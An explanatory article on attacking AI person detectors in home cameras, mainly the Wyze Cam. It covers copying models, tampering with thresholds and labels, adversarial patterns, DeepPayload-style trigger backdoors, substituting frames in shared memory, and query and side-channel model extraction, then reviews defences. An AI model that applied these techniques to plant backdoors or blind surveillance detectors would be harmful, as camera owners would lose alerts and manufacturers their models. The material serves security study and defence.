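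Footage is simpler to protect because a camera rarely needs to read its old recordings. It could encrypt each clip with a new random key, encrypt that key with Flock's public key, and then delete the unencrypted copy of the random key. Decrypting the clip would then require Flock's private key, which would be kept on a remote server. Someone who stole the camera would get the public key, but couldn't use it to decrypt the clips.

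That method can't protect the neural networks. The camera has to load them every time it starts, so it must always be able to decrypt them, and anyone who controls its software can decrypt them too.

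## The Wyze Cam's person detector, copied and altered

At the DEF CON convention in August 2024, Tracey and colleagues described how they had copied the person detector in Wyze's home cameras, changed what the camera reported about people, and looked for pictures that would hide a person from the detector. Copying the model was the easiest part, because Wyze had not encrypted it and anyone could download the files from its server.

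### What is in the model file

The team started with an older camera, the Wyze Cam V3, and got root access with a public tool that works on old firmware. In a folder of ten files, they found the library that contains the detector. It included a large block of data whose name suggested person detection. To check, they studied the model-loading functions and found that these can read a model from memory as well as from a separate file.

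They then wrote a small program to read the V3's model. The block begins with a header that identifies the format and gives the size of the picture the model expects, which is 448 by 256 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so the model takes in 344,064 numbers. After the header come the layers, which are the steps of the calculation. A typical step in a layer is

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

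where the *x* values come from the picture or the previous layer, *f* is a simple fixed function, and the *w* values and *b* are weights.

Finding good weights takes many labeled pictures and a lot of computing, but afterward they are stored as numbers. If they aren't encrypted, an attacker can copy them like any other file without understanding what they do. An attacker who can't read the storage needs another method, such as measuring the chip's radio emissions.

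Running the copied model was harder than copying it. The V3 Pro stores its detector in a newer format designed for the accelerator in its Ingenic chip, and the team could not emulate that accelerator on an ordinary computer. They wrote a test program that ran on the camera, but it drew boxes in the wrong places, so they used Wyze's own detection program on the camera for all their tests.

### Changing the threshold and the labels

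Suppose the detector gives someone at the door a score of 0.82. The owner gets an alert because the score is above Wyze's threshold of 0.5. If an intruder with root access raises the threshold to 0.9, the same score causes no alert. The 0.9 is an example, since Tracey and colleagues don't report the value they used.

The model is unchanged, so comparing its hash with the original's would not reveal the tampering. A manufacturer that signs the model should therefore sign the threshold and label files too.

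The labels are just as easy to change, because the detector identifies each kind of object by a number and a settings file matches each number to a name. The team made a person appear as a package by editing that file. The change affected detections of whole people, although SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024) describes the camera as mistaking a face for a box. When the team covered everything in a photo except the face, the camera did not detect a person.

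An owner can discover either change by walking past the camera and looking at the alert, though few people do this regularly. A restart may undo the change, because the settings files are in a temporary folder that the camera fills from Wyze's server, and many Linux devices lose the contents of such folders when they lose power. An attacker would then have to change the files again, or add a program that does so at every start.

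### The car and the dog

Root access also let the team test the detector on any picture. They gave the detection program a separate area of shared memory, so that the camera's live video would not interfere, and sent it images from a computer. The program doesn't normally pass its scores to the rest of the camera, so they turned on its debug messages to see the scores.

The researchers digitally placed objects from the detector's other classes over photos of people and kept the ones that lowered the person score most. Then they printed these objects and held them in front of the camera.

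| Printed picture | Person score | Score for the printed object | Person score with the picture masked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No person detected | 0.87 (vehicle) | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.74 (pet) | 0.81 |

For the last column, the team digitally masked out the car or dog and ran the same photo again. The detector then found the person easily, so the printed object itself had affected the earlier result, not just the board covering part of the person's body.

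Neither picture would be much use to a burglar. The table covers only two photos, so it doesn't show how often the pictures would work, and the dog brought the score only 0.05 below the threshold. Small changes in distance or angle altered the outcome, and Tracey and colleagues call the pictures "too temperamental for practical use". The camera also detected a vehicle or a pet, which could itself trigger an alert. Someone carrying a poster to the front door would probably set off an ordinary motion alert as well.

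Holding up a picture is less dependable than changing the settings, which requires root access, but it can be done without any access to the camera's software. An attacker who copies the detector and can run it freely might be able to develop a more reliable picture.

### What Wyze has done since

The team got into the V3 Pro by injecting commands through the name of the Wi-Fi network. Wyze fixed this flaw in January 2024, before the team could report it. Wyze's list of security fixes shows that the company corrected the same kind of flaw on seven camera and doorbell models between January 18 and 24. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6247* (2024), which covers the V3, an attacker had to be physically present.

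In March 2024, Wyze released the Cam V4 with the mistake back in its firmware. According to HiddenLayer's *Wyze Cam v4 Vulnerability Report* (2024), an attacker within Bluetooth range could exploit it during setup, and the injected command ran again after every restart. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on June 3, and Wyze released a fix on July 11, 38 days later. Wyze's *Report a Security Vulnerability* now gives a target of about three to four weeks for fixing confirmed flaws.

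These fixes closed a way to get the root access an intruder needs to edit the detector's settings, but they did nothing to prevent copying of the model. Wyze's later improvements mostly concern accounts and video. Tom's Guide's *Wyze security cameras are (finally) getting a lot more secure* lists stronger logins, a program that pays researchers for reporting flaws, and testing by outside companies. Wyze's *Introducing VerifiedView* describes a mark on every recording that identifies the owner's account, so that a cloud error doesn't show the video to someone else. Wyze's security page doesn't mention encrypting the detector or signing its settings, though the company could be doing so without advertising it.

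The V4 may at least resist altered firmware. In *Wyze Cam v4*, a discussion on Wyze's forum, owners write that the camera has secure boot and that this stops replacement firmware such as Thingino from running. Wyze has not confirmed this in that discussion. Secure boot would not protect the thresholds if the V4, like the older cameras, downloads them as ordinary files after starting.

### What a copied model is worth to a competitor

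A competitor could save development costs by copying the detector. Wyze writes that building on-camera AI for each model takes a lot of work and research. A company using the same Ingenic chip might be able to run Wyze's file almost unchanged, since Tracey and colleagues found the necessary libraries in a public code repository.

Anyone can download a good person detector for free, so copying the Wyze Cam's detector mainly saves an attacker the work of fitting one to the camera's chip and to the view from a security camera. According to Wyze's support page, on-camera detection is slightly less accurate than the company's cloud service. An attacker can't copy the cloud models from the camera because they aren't stored on it.

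Researchers have measured model copying on phones at a much larger scale. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study that found no protection for the models in 41 percent of apps with machine learning. In the same study, researchers could extract models from 66 percent of the apps that did protect them, so about 80 percent of all the apps had models that were unprotected or could be extracted. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later study of about 210,000 Android apps, in which researchers could extract only 49 percent of the models.

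The studies looked at different apps and counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that protection improved. DeMistify, another tool in the same review, copied models and also got them working in its own scripts for 1,250 of 1,511 apps.

AI models stored on phones are often easy to find because common file formats have recognizable markers. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) identified the model in Google's image filter for Android by four characters near the start of the file. Android phones share this model, so an image that fools one copy of it should fool the filter on other phones.

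### Turning a phone model back into one that can be studied

To fool a detector, an attacker needs to know which changes to a picture would lower the person score. Tracey and colleagues had to try pictures and look at the results. A more efficient method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each input number increases slightly. Estimating the gradient by changing one number at a time would take 344,064 extra runs of the model for a picture of the size the V3's model expects. More efficient ways of estimating it need fewer runs, but still many.

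With a complete working copy, a computer can calculate the whole gradient by going backward through the layers once, as it does in training. The attacker then changes every number a little in the direction that lowers the score:

new value = old value − step × sign(gradient)

Repeating this while limiting the total change can produce a picture that looks normal to a human viewer but in which the detector no longer finds a person.

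Models on phones usually can't do the backward calculation, because phones only need to run them, not train them. Zhou, Gao and colleagues built a tool, REOM, that restores it (*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, 2024). They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. Existing conversion tools could turn only 16 of them back into trainable models. REOM converted 226, or 92.6 percent.

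Much of the difficulty is that phone models often store weights as whole numbers from 0 to 255 to save space and time. A file also gives a zero point and a scale for recovering the approximate original:

weight = (stored number − zero point) × scale

For example, a stored 140 with a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.02 gives a weight of 0.24. REOM does this calculation in advance and stores the result as an ordinary decimal number. It also replaces phone-only steps with equivalent combinations of standard ones. When it doesn't recognize a step, it looks for one with a similar name and compares their results on 100 random inputs. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated steps that it couldn't match.

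Zhou and colleagues tested nine of the converted models on labeled pictures, and each one's accuracy was within 1.36 percentage points of the original's. They then used these nine to create misleading pictures and tried them on the original phone models. For comparison, they did the same with similar public models that they had retrained for each task. The table shows the share of pictures that the original model got wrong for five of the nine.

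| What the phone model recognizes | Converted copy, very small change | Similar model, very small change | Converted copy, change 100 times larger | Similar model, change 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 89% | 5% | 99.7% | 10% |
| Plants | 72% | 3% | 99.9% | 41% |
| Insects | 42% | 0.6% | 96% | 24% |
| Fruit | 3% | 0% | 99.6% | 4% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 12% |

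The paper's best-known result, an increase from 10.23 to 89.03 percent, applies only to the general-object model. The lower figure comes from a change made with the similar model, and the higher one from a change 100 times smaller made with the copy. With very small changes, the copy fooled four of the nine models less than 3 percent of the time. With the larger change, the copy fooled all nine at least 96 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 41 percent for the similar models, so an exact copy is much more useful to an attacker than a model that merely does the same job.

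Zhou and colleagues ran these tests on phone models that name the subject of a picture, not on camera detectors that draw boxes around people. Their method also works only if a model can be translated into a common exchange format. The conversion tools that Tracey and colleagues found for Ingenic's chips translate in the opposite direction, from common formats to the chip's own. Someone would have to write the reverse translation before REOM could help with a Wyze camera. The HiddenLayer team had already done part of that work by figuring out how the V3's file lists its layers.

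### From a changed file to a person in front of a camera

The misleading pictures in the REOM tests were digital files. A burglar can't edit the frames inside a camera without hacking it, and a change too faint to see would probably not survive being printed and then filmed through a cheap lens in changing light. Real-world attacks therefore use large, visible patterns.

*UV-Attack* (2025) tested a clothing pattern designed with full knowledge of the Faster R-CNN detector. In videos of the wearer lasting about a minute each, the attack succeeded 84 percent of the time in a hallway, 83 percent on a lawn and 80 percent in a library, at the same 0.5 threshold that Wyze uses for alerts. The HiddenLayer team had far less success with a picture of a dog.

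Even so, the pattern would not reliably prevent an alert. A minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. If the success rates count frames, the detector still found the person in about 290 to 360 of them. Suppose a camera checks one frame per second and someone wearing the pattern takes five seconds to reach the door. If the checks were independent, a pattern that works 84 percent of the time would hide the wearer in all five with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent. In practice, neighboring frames are similar, so the wearer's chances would depend heavily on the angle of approach.

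Patterns can also fool person detectors at night. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) used a real infrared camera and a public detector, YOLOv5. The researchers compared their pattern with a plain white one of the same kind, which helps separate the effect of the design from the effect of wearing something bright.

Both studies used public detectors rather than models copied from a camera. Attackers might not need a copy if a pattern designed for one detector also fooled others. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes complete knowledge of one person detector but expects its patches to work on unknown ones too. The similar models did poorly in the REOM tests, which is a reason to doubt this, though large visible patterns may carry over better than faint changes.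 To settle the question, researchers could design one pattern with a camera's own detector and another with a public one, then wear both in front of that camera.

Protecting the model's file would not prevent an attack made with a public detector. The manufacturer would have to make the camera's detector harder to fool, for example by training it on the patterns used in such attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that 6 of the 17 attack studies they reviewed involved misleading inputs, but none of the 44 defense studies addressed them. Their search probably exaggerates the gap, because it included terms such as "obfuscation" and "model protection" but none about training detectors to resist misleading pictures.

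### Hidden behavior planted in a model

An owner who tests a camera by walking past it will notice if its detection threshold has been raised. A backdoor in the model is harder to find, because the detector works normally until a particular trigger object appears. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed how to add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it or having the original training data.

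Their method adds a second, very small neural network that looks only for the trigger. If its score is above 0.5, a switch *m* becomes 1, and otherwise it is 0. The final output is then

output = *m* × attacker's answer + (1 − *m*) × original answer

Suppose the original detector gives a person a score of 0.82 and the attacker's substitute score is 0.05. The altered detector outputs 0.82 and the owner gets an alert, unless the person holds up the trigger, in which case it outputs 0.05 and the owner gets no alert.

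Li and colleagues trained the small network with five photos of each trigger, which they pasted into thousands of ordinary pictures at different sizes and angles. To test it, they asked 30 people to take 12 photos each, with and without the triggers. The network was most accurate, at 93.5 percent, when the trigger was a warning symbol on a phone screen. The paper calls this figure the backdoor's success rate, but the figure also includes photos in which the network correctly found no trigger. The network recognized the symbol in 89.3 percent of the photos that contained it, and a handwritten letter T in only 58.1 percent.

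The addition was hard to notice in normal use. It slowed five common models by less than 2 milliseconds per picture and lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on 116 Android apps, and 54 of them ran normally with the altered model. Of the 62 that failed, 34 resisted repackaging, for instance by checking the developer's signature. The researchers consider this the only real protection they found, because the other failures came from file formats and inputs that their tool did not yet support. These 34 apps might still accept an altered model delivered another way, such as through an unprotected download.

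The paper illustrates its attack with an intruder who carries a trigger object past a smart camera, but its experiments used phone apps, standard image models and volunteers' photos. The method would need changes to work on the Wyze detector, which has its own file format and outputs a list of boxes. An attacker would also need a way to put the altered model on the camera. Tracey and colleagues could probably have done this with their root access, but they report changing only the settings.

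Researchers have since found other ways to plant hidden behavior in phone models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on phone AI, sorts the methods into three groups. The first adds parts to a finished model, as *DeepPayload* does. The second exploits the rounding of weights used to shrink a model to fit on a phone, so the hidden behavior may not appear until after the developer has tested the full version. The third hides information in images.

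An attacker can also change the picture before it reaches the model, without altering the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which this worked in 81.56 percent of 320 phone apps. The Wyze camera's shared memory is well suited to such an attack because the detection program analyzes whatever image it finds there. HiddenLayer's researchers used that memory to submit test pictures, and an intruder with root access might use it to give the detector a picture of an empty doorstep while the owner's video shows the burglar.

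Checking a signature on the model would detect a *DeepPayload* backdoor, because the added network changes the file. The check would miss a false picture placed in shared memory, since that attack leaves the model and its settings unchanged. To prevent it, the manufacturer has to keep the intruder from getting root access or isolate the path between the image sensor and the detector from the rest of the camera's software.

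## Recovering a model from a chip that keeps it secret

A manufacturer can prevent the simple copying that worked on the Wyze Cam by encrypting the model and keeping the key in the camera's hardware. An attacker can still try to imitate the model by studying its outputs, or to work out its weights by measuring the chip while it runs.

### What encryption protects and what it costs

The camera has to decrypt the model at every start. If ordinary software does the decryption, an intruder with root access can read the weights from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area that can also hold a camera's private keys, prevents this. Code in the TEE gets the key from the hardware and decrypts the model into memory that the main operating system can't read. The main program passes a picture to the TEE and gets back labels and bounding boxes. An intruder with root access can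 use the model but can't copy it, as long as secure boot keeps altered code out of the TEE.

Decrypting the model adds little delay overall, since a camera rarely restarts. Isolating the model in the TEE slows the camera more. Manufacturers usually reserve only a small part of a chip's memory for the TEE, and a model that doesn't fit has to be loaded in pieces for every frame. The TEE also normally runs on the main processor, while a camera depends on its accelerator for speed. Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, can run a common image-recognition network at almost 400 frames per second, according to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025). A camera that moved its network from such a chip to the main processor would lose much of that speed.

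The TEE could control the accelerator instead. The hardware would then have to stop the main operating system from reading the accelerator's memory, and the TEE would need extra code to run the accelerator. Any flaw in that code could expose the model. Another compromise is to protect only some of the network's layers, but then an attacker can copy the unprotected layers and train replacements for the rest.

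About half of the defense studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed address model theft. Isolation is one of the main methods, but they warn that many researchers have found ways around it. Even a TEE without flaws has to return answers, and the chip still uses power and emits radio waves as it computes. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that recovered weights with high accuracy from an AMD accelerator protected by encryption, though according to the summary in *TPUXtract*, it recovered only the first two layers. The chip's maker is another risk. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory that altered hardware could hide a model's weights in ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions.

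### Learning from the camera's answers

An attacker who can't read the model can still ask it questions. They send it many pictures, record its answers, and use them to train a surrogate model, an imitation of the original. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, describe the training as a search for the surrogate with the lowest total loss:

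total loss = sum over all pictures *x* of ℓ(*f*′(*x*), *f*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the original model's answer, *f*′(*x*) is the surrogate's, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A common choice for ℓ is the cross-entropy,

ℓ = −(*p*₁ log *q*₁ + *p*₂ log *q*₂ + …)

where each *p* is the original's score for one class and each *q* is the surrogate's. Suppose the original gives a picture 0.82 for "person" and 0.18 for "no person". The loss is lowest when the surrogate gives exactly the same scores, so training pulls it toward them.

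If the attacker sees only the label "person", they have to train the surrogate on 1 and 0 instead of 0.82 and 0.18, which pushes it toward complete certainty. A picture that scored 0.51 gets the same label as one that scored 0.99, so the attacker can't tell which pictures scored near 0.5. Those pictures reveal the most about the original model's decision boundary.

A network with a single layer and a single output shows how much a score can give away. Its score is

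score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The attacker can undo this step, because log(score / (1 − score)) equals the sum. Each exact score therefore gives one equation for the unknown weights, and *n* + 1 well-chosen pictures are enough to solve for all of them. A label shows only whether the sum is above or below zero, so the attacker needs far more pictures to get close to the same weights.

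Real detectors have many layers, and their weights are harder to recover. Researchers have recovered the exact weights of some deeper networks by finding inputs at which a part of the network switches on or off. But as Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues explain in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), those attacks work on fairly small networks and rely on high-precision numbers, typically 64-bit. Devices usually calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

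A surrogate model can be useful without having the same weights as the original. Its accuracy is how often it is right. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines its fidelity as how closely it matches the original, including the original's mistakes. Two models that detect people may each be right about 90 of 100 pictures but agree on only 80, if they fail on different ones. A competitor mostly wants accuracy, but someone who wants to walk past a particular camera unnoticed needs fidelity, because they have to know what that camera's detector misses.

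Cloud companies defend against such copying by limiting how many queries a customer can submit, watching for unusual patterns, and rounding or adding noise to scores. A query limit makes little sense on a camera, which has to process pictures all day. At 400 frames per second, an Edge TPU could process 34.6 million queries in 24 hours. The attacker needs a way to submit pictures, but an intruder with root access may have one, as on the Wyze Cam. A TEE that accepts pictures from the main program would also accept pictures from an intruder.

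Withholding the scores is a better defense, because an owner needs only the alert. The TEE must then hold the alert threshold too. If an intruder could change the threshold, they could recover a picture's score from the alerts alone. For example, a picture that triggers an alert at 0.5 but not at 0.75 has a score between the two. Seven tests, each halving the possible range, would give the score to within 0.01.

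### Reading a weight from a chip's power use

A side channel is information that leaks from a chip's power use, radio emissions or timing. Switching a bit between zero and one takes energy, so the power used in one step depends slightly on how many one-bits the result contains, or on how many bits change from the previous result. An attacker can measure this at the power supply or with a small probe held close to the chip. The recording of one run is called a trace.

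Correlation power analysis, which cryptographers developed to steal encryption keys, recovers secret weights from these traces. The attacker gives the chip known inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how many one-bits the guess would produce, and checks how well the prediction fits the measurements.

Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The chip calculates 3, 9, 15 and 21, which in binary are 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101 and contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. The attacker can't see these products, but without noise the measurements rise and fall exactly with the four counts. The attacker then calculates the counts for each candidate weight and correlates them with the measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

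| Candidate weight | Predicted one-bits | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 (the true weight) | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |

For candidate 5, the true counts average 2.75 and differ from that average by −0.75, −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. The predicted counts average 3 and differ from that average by −1, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 + 0 = 0.

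Candidates 1 and 2 predict the same counts because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can't tell them apart, but this doesn't matter here because both fit badly. Candidate 6 is a problem because it is twice the true weight, 3, and so fits equally well. More inputs wouldn't help the attacker choose between 3 and 6.

The attacker can often separate such pairs because a network adds its products together. Suppose the chip starts from 1 and adds the product. With a weight of 3, it gets 4, 10, 16 and 22, which have 1, 2, 1 and 3 one-bits. With a weight of 6, it gets 7, 19, 31 and 43, which have 3, 3, 5 and 4. The correlation between these two series is −0.09, so only one of the candidates can fit.

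The sums also let the attacker work on one weight at a time. A chip can't add up a whole layer in one step, so it produces a series of partial sums:

new sum = previous sum + weight × input

Once the attacker knows the previous sum and the input, only one weight is unknown. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) counts 35,330 possible 16-bit values between −5 and 5, the range that contains most trained weights. Testing nine weights one at a time therefore takes about 318,000 guesses, while testing every combination would take about 9 × 10⁴⁰.

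### What researchers have recovered from real chips

*TPUXtract* recovers a network's structure but none of its weights. The structure includes the type of each layer, the number and size of its filters (small groups of weights that the network slides across the picture), and how the layers connect. An attacker usually has to know the structure before looking for the weights.

Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a Google development board, scanned the Edge TPU with a probe on a motorized table, and placed the probe where the signal was strongest. Then, for each layer of the network in turn, they recorded the emissions of up to 5,530 possible configurations and chose the one that best matched the unknown network's trace.

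The method identified 99.91 percent of the details correctly across 18 real-world networks. The errors were small, such as counting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. It made no errors on the three object detectors. However, those networks contain layers that join the outputs of earlier layers, and the researchers assumed an attacker would correctly guess which outputs each one joined.

The attack takes about three hours per layer, so it would take 13 days for a detector with 104 layers and 30 days for one with 242. The attacker must also be able to run other networks on the same kind of chip. The development board allowed this, but a camera with secure boot might not, in which case the attacker would have to make the comparison recordings on a separate board. Kurian and colleagues reported the weakness to Google.

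*BarraCUDA* describes an attack to recover a neural network's weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers used in robots and smart cameras. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the network's structure. They first studied an identical board to learn when each partial sum appears in a trace, then measured the target board.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
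| Type of weight | 16-bit, with fractions | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Weights and similar values recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports about 15 million traces from the ten days of measurement, which is roughly 17 per second. The 9,564 recovered values are less than 1 percent of the millions in the network. At six minutes per weight, a single graphics processor would need more than 11 years to recover a million weights, though an attacker could divide the work among many processors.

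On the newer Orin Nano, each partial sum depends on up to four weights. Guessing all four would mean testing about 4.3 billion combinations, so the researchers isolated one weight by setting the other inputs to zero. This is easy in the first layer, where the attacker chooses the picture, but much harder in deeper layers, where the inputs come from the previous layer.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access to the boards. That advice doesn't help a camera maker much, since an attacker can buy the camera.

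A second attack, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), came from largely the same group and needed fewer measurements. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small test network on the Orin Nano, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight. *Kraken* modeled the energy use of 32 calculations that the chip performs together, while *BarraCUDA* modeled only one. It also combined several moments at which the chip used the same weight, which reduced the number of traces for one weight to about 10,000. However, the attack was again on 8-bit weights in a first layer, with inputs the attackers chose.

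*Kraken* also reports detecting leakage from a desktop graphics card up to a meter away, through glass. Detecting a signal at that distance is much easier than recovering a model from it. The attacks on the Jetson boards all needed a probe next to the chip or its power circuits.

### Why a neural network is harder to read than an encryption key

Qaiss and colleagues examined whether correlation power analysis could recover a whole trained network. Three of them had also worked on both Jetson attacks. To separate the basic difficulty from measurement problems, the team simulated an attacker who sees the exact number of one-bits, or of changed bits, at every step, with no noise.

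For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of attack on AES, the standard encryption method. The figures for the networks are the number of traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 step attacked | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
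| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are image-recognition networks with about the same number of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers. Depth therefore seems to matter more than the number of weights. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours of GPU time and cost more than $5,000.

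Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number had doubled at every layer after the second, the eleventh would have needed 256,000, but 20,000 produced a working copy of the network. Either the growth slows down or the later layers tolerate more errors. Three networks are too few to establish a precise rule, but they clearly show that deeper networks are harder to copy.

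Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. Two nearly equal weights in a neural network give nearly equal products, and rounding can make the sums identical, whereas a wrong guess at an AES key predicts a very different result because changing one bit of the key scrambles the output. In 16-bit floating point, the next value after 1 is 1.0009765625, but the next value after 8 is 8.0078125, so larger sums are rounded more coarsely. Suppose the running sum is 8 and the input is 0.5. A weight of 0.100 adds 0.0500 and a weight of 0.101 adds 0.0505, but the chip rounds both sums to 8.046875, so measuring that sum cannot show which weight the chip used.

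The problem gets worse as a sum grows. For the first weight in a sum, the right value and its nearest neighbor gave the same result about 25 percent of the time. This rose to about 50 percent for the second weight and approached 100 percent for weights late in a long sum.

Deeper layers also receive less varied inputs, because a network that recognizes objects gradually discards everything else about a picture, and many of its intermediate values become zero. In the worked example, the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 separated candidate 5 from the true weight. If all four inputs had been 1, the predicted count for each candidate would have been the same every time, and the measurements could not have told the candidates apart. Earlier attacks used random noise as input. Qaiss and colleagues got better results with photographs of the kind the network was built to recognize, because these produced more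 variety in the deeper layers.

### What realistic noise does

Real measurements contain far more noise than signal. The number of one-bits in a random 16-bit number typically differs from its average by about 2. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* measurements at 850 on the same scale.

Averaging *n* measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*. By a rough calculation, reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes (850/2)², or about 180,000, traces. Reducing it to a fifth of that size takes 25 times as many, about 4.5 million. Separating two candidates whose predictions are almost the same takes even more traces.

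The team got the figure of 850 by reproducing the *BarraCUDA* setting, with randomly chosen weights and the correct earlier values supplied at every step. With 12.24 million simulated traces, they recovered 86 percent of the attacked weights exactly in the first layer and 76 percent in the second, in line with the original results. A real thief would be attacking a trained network without the correct earlier values. Under those conditions, the same number of traces recovered only 33.9 percent of the first layer and 1.74 percent of the second, so recovering even the first layer takes well over ten million traces.

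These simulations used only 16-bit numbers with fractional parts. Qaiss and colleagues say that whole-number networks may be easier to attack because they avoid some of the rounding problems. The lack of whole-number tests is a large gap for cameras, since small accelerators often use whole numbers and the Edge TPU requires 8-bit ones. *Kraken*'s success with 8-bit weights suggests that the first layer of such a network could be recovered. Nobody has yet shown that a complete trained detector can be.

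### Why an approximate copy is easier

A copied neural network can work well even if thousands of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit is useless. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces were enough to produce a copy of the eight-layer network that matched the original's accuracy of about 84 percent, though even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight exactly.

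The rounding that hides the correct weight from the attacker also hides the effect of a wrong one. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 percent of the sums returned to their original values within a few steps. Networks also commonly replace negative values with zero, so if the right weight gives −0.30 and the wrong one gives −0.31, both become 0 and the error disappears.

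With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the attack reversed the sign of every weight in one part of the last layer. The copy therefore kept misjudging one class of object, and its accuracy fell sharply. An attacker can find this error with a few labeled pictures and flip the signs back.

Misleading pictures designed with the approximate copy from 5,000 traces fooled the original about as often as those designed with an exact copy. An attacker who recovered only the first few layers could keep those, train the rest, and reach nearly the original's accuracy with much less training data. The same method would work against a camera that keeps only some of its layers in a TEE.

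### Masking and randomly changing weights

Masking hides a secret number by splitting it into random parts. Suppose a chip calculates with numbers from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. It can split a weight of 3 into 200 and 59, which add up to 259 and so wrap around to 3. In the next run it might use 90 and 169. The chip multiplies the input by each part separately and adds the results. The power used for either multiplication depends on a random number, so it no longer correlates with the weight.

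Masking requires the chip to do at least twice as many multiplications and generate new random numbers for every run. Replacing negative values with zero also becomes complicated, because the chip has to tell whether a sum is negative without putting its parts together. Horvath and colleagues warn that masking may make a network too slow for live video, but they didn't measure the slowdown. According to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, masking is too demanding for very small processors. Effective masking also needs specially designed hardware, according to *No TPU Left Behind*, so it can't be added to cameras already on sale.

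Horvath and colleagues suggest a way to make the attack harder on 16-bit networks with less overhead. Each sum usually starts at zero and ends with the addition of a secret constant. If the chip started with the constant instead, the attacker would have to guess it together with the first weight, which would multiply the number of combinations by up to 65,536.

*No TPU Left Behind* reports measurements of a defense that needs no new hardware. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights but the same function, and the chip chooses among them at random for every picture. Three versions of each of ten layers give 59,049 possible combinations. Accuracy changed by less than 1 percent. Model size and running time grew in proportion to the number of versions, so three versions need roughly three times the storage and calculation, which may be too much for a camera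 with little memory or a slow chip.

To test the protection, Kurian and colleagues compared traces from a fixed picture with traces from random ones:

*t* = difference between the averages ÷ √(variance₁/*n*₁ + variance₂/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of traces. An absolute value of *t* above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. Changing the weights at random increases the variance and so reduces *t*, which fell below 4.5 for most of the network. But *t* doubles when an attacker collects four times as many traces. The defense therefore slows the attack, but a patient attacker may still succeed, particularly against the layers that stayed above the threshold.

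### Watermarks

A watermark helps a developer recognize a stolen model. The developer trains the network to give prearranged, unusual answers to a few secret pictures, much as an attacker plants a backdoor. If a competitor's camera gives the same answers, it probably contains a copy. With ten secret pictures and five possible answers to each, a model that answered at random would match all ten about once in 9.8 million tries. Real models don't answer at random, so the developer should first check that unrelated detectors don't give the same unusual answers.

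Unlike masking, a watermark does not increase running time, because the network stays the same size. It may reduce accuracy somewhat, since the developer deliberately teaches the network wrong answers. The loss depends on the network and the secret pictures, so the manufacturer has to measure it on its own detector.

An exact copy of the file keeps the watermark, and an approximate copy made through a side channel probably does too if its errors are small. A surrogate trained on the camera's answers may not, because the attacker is unlikely to send the secret pictures by chance. Further training can weaken the watermark in any copy. A watermark also doesn't help against someone who privately uses a stolen model to design a misleading picture, because that copy never appears in a product the developer could test.

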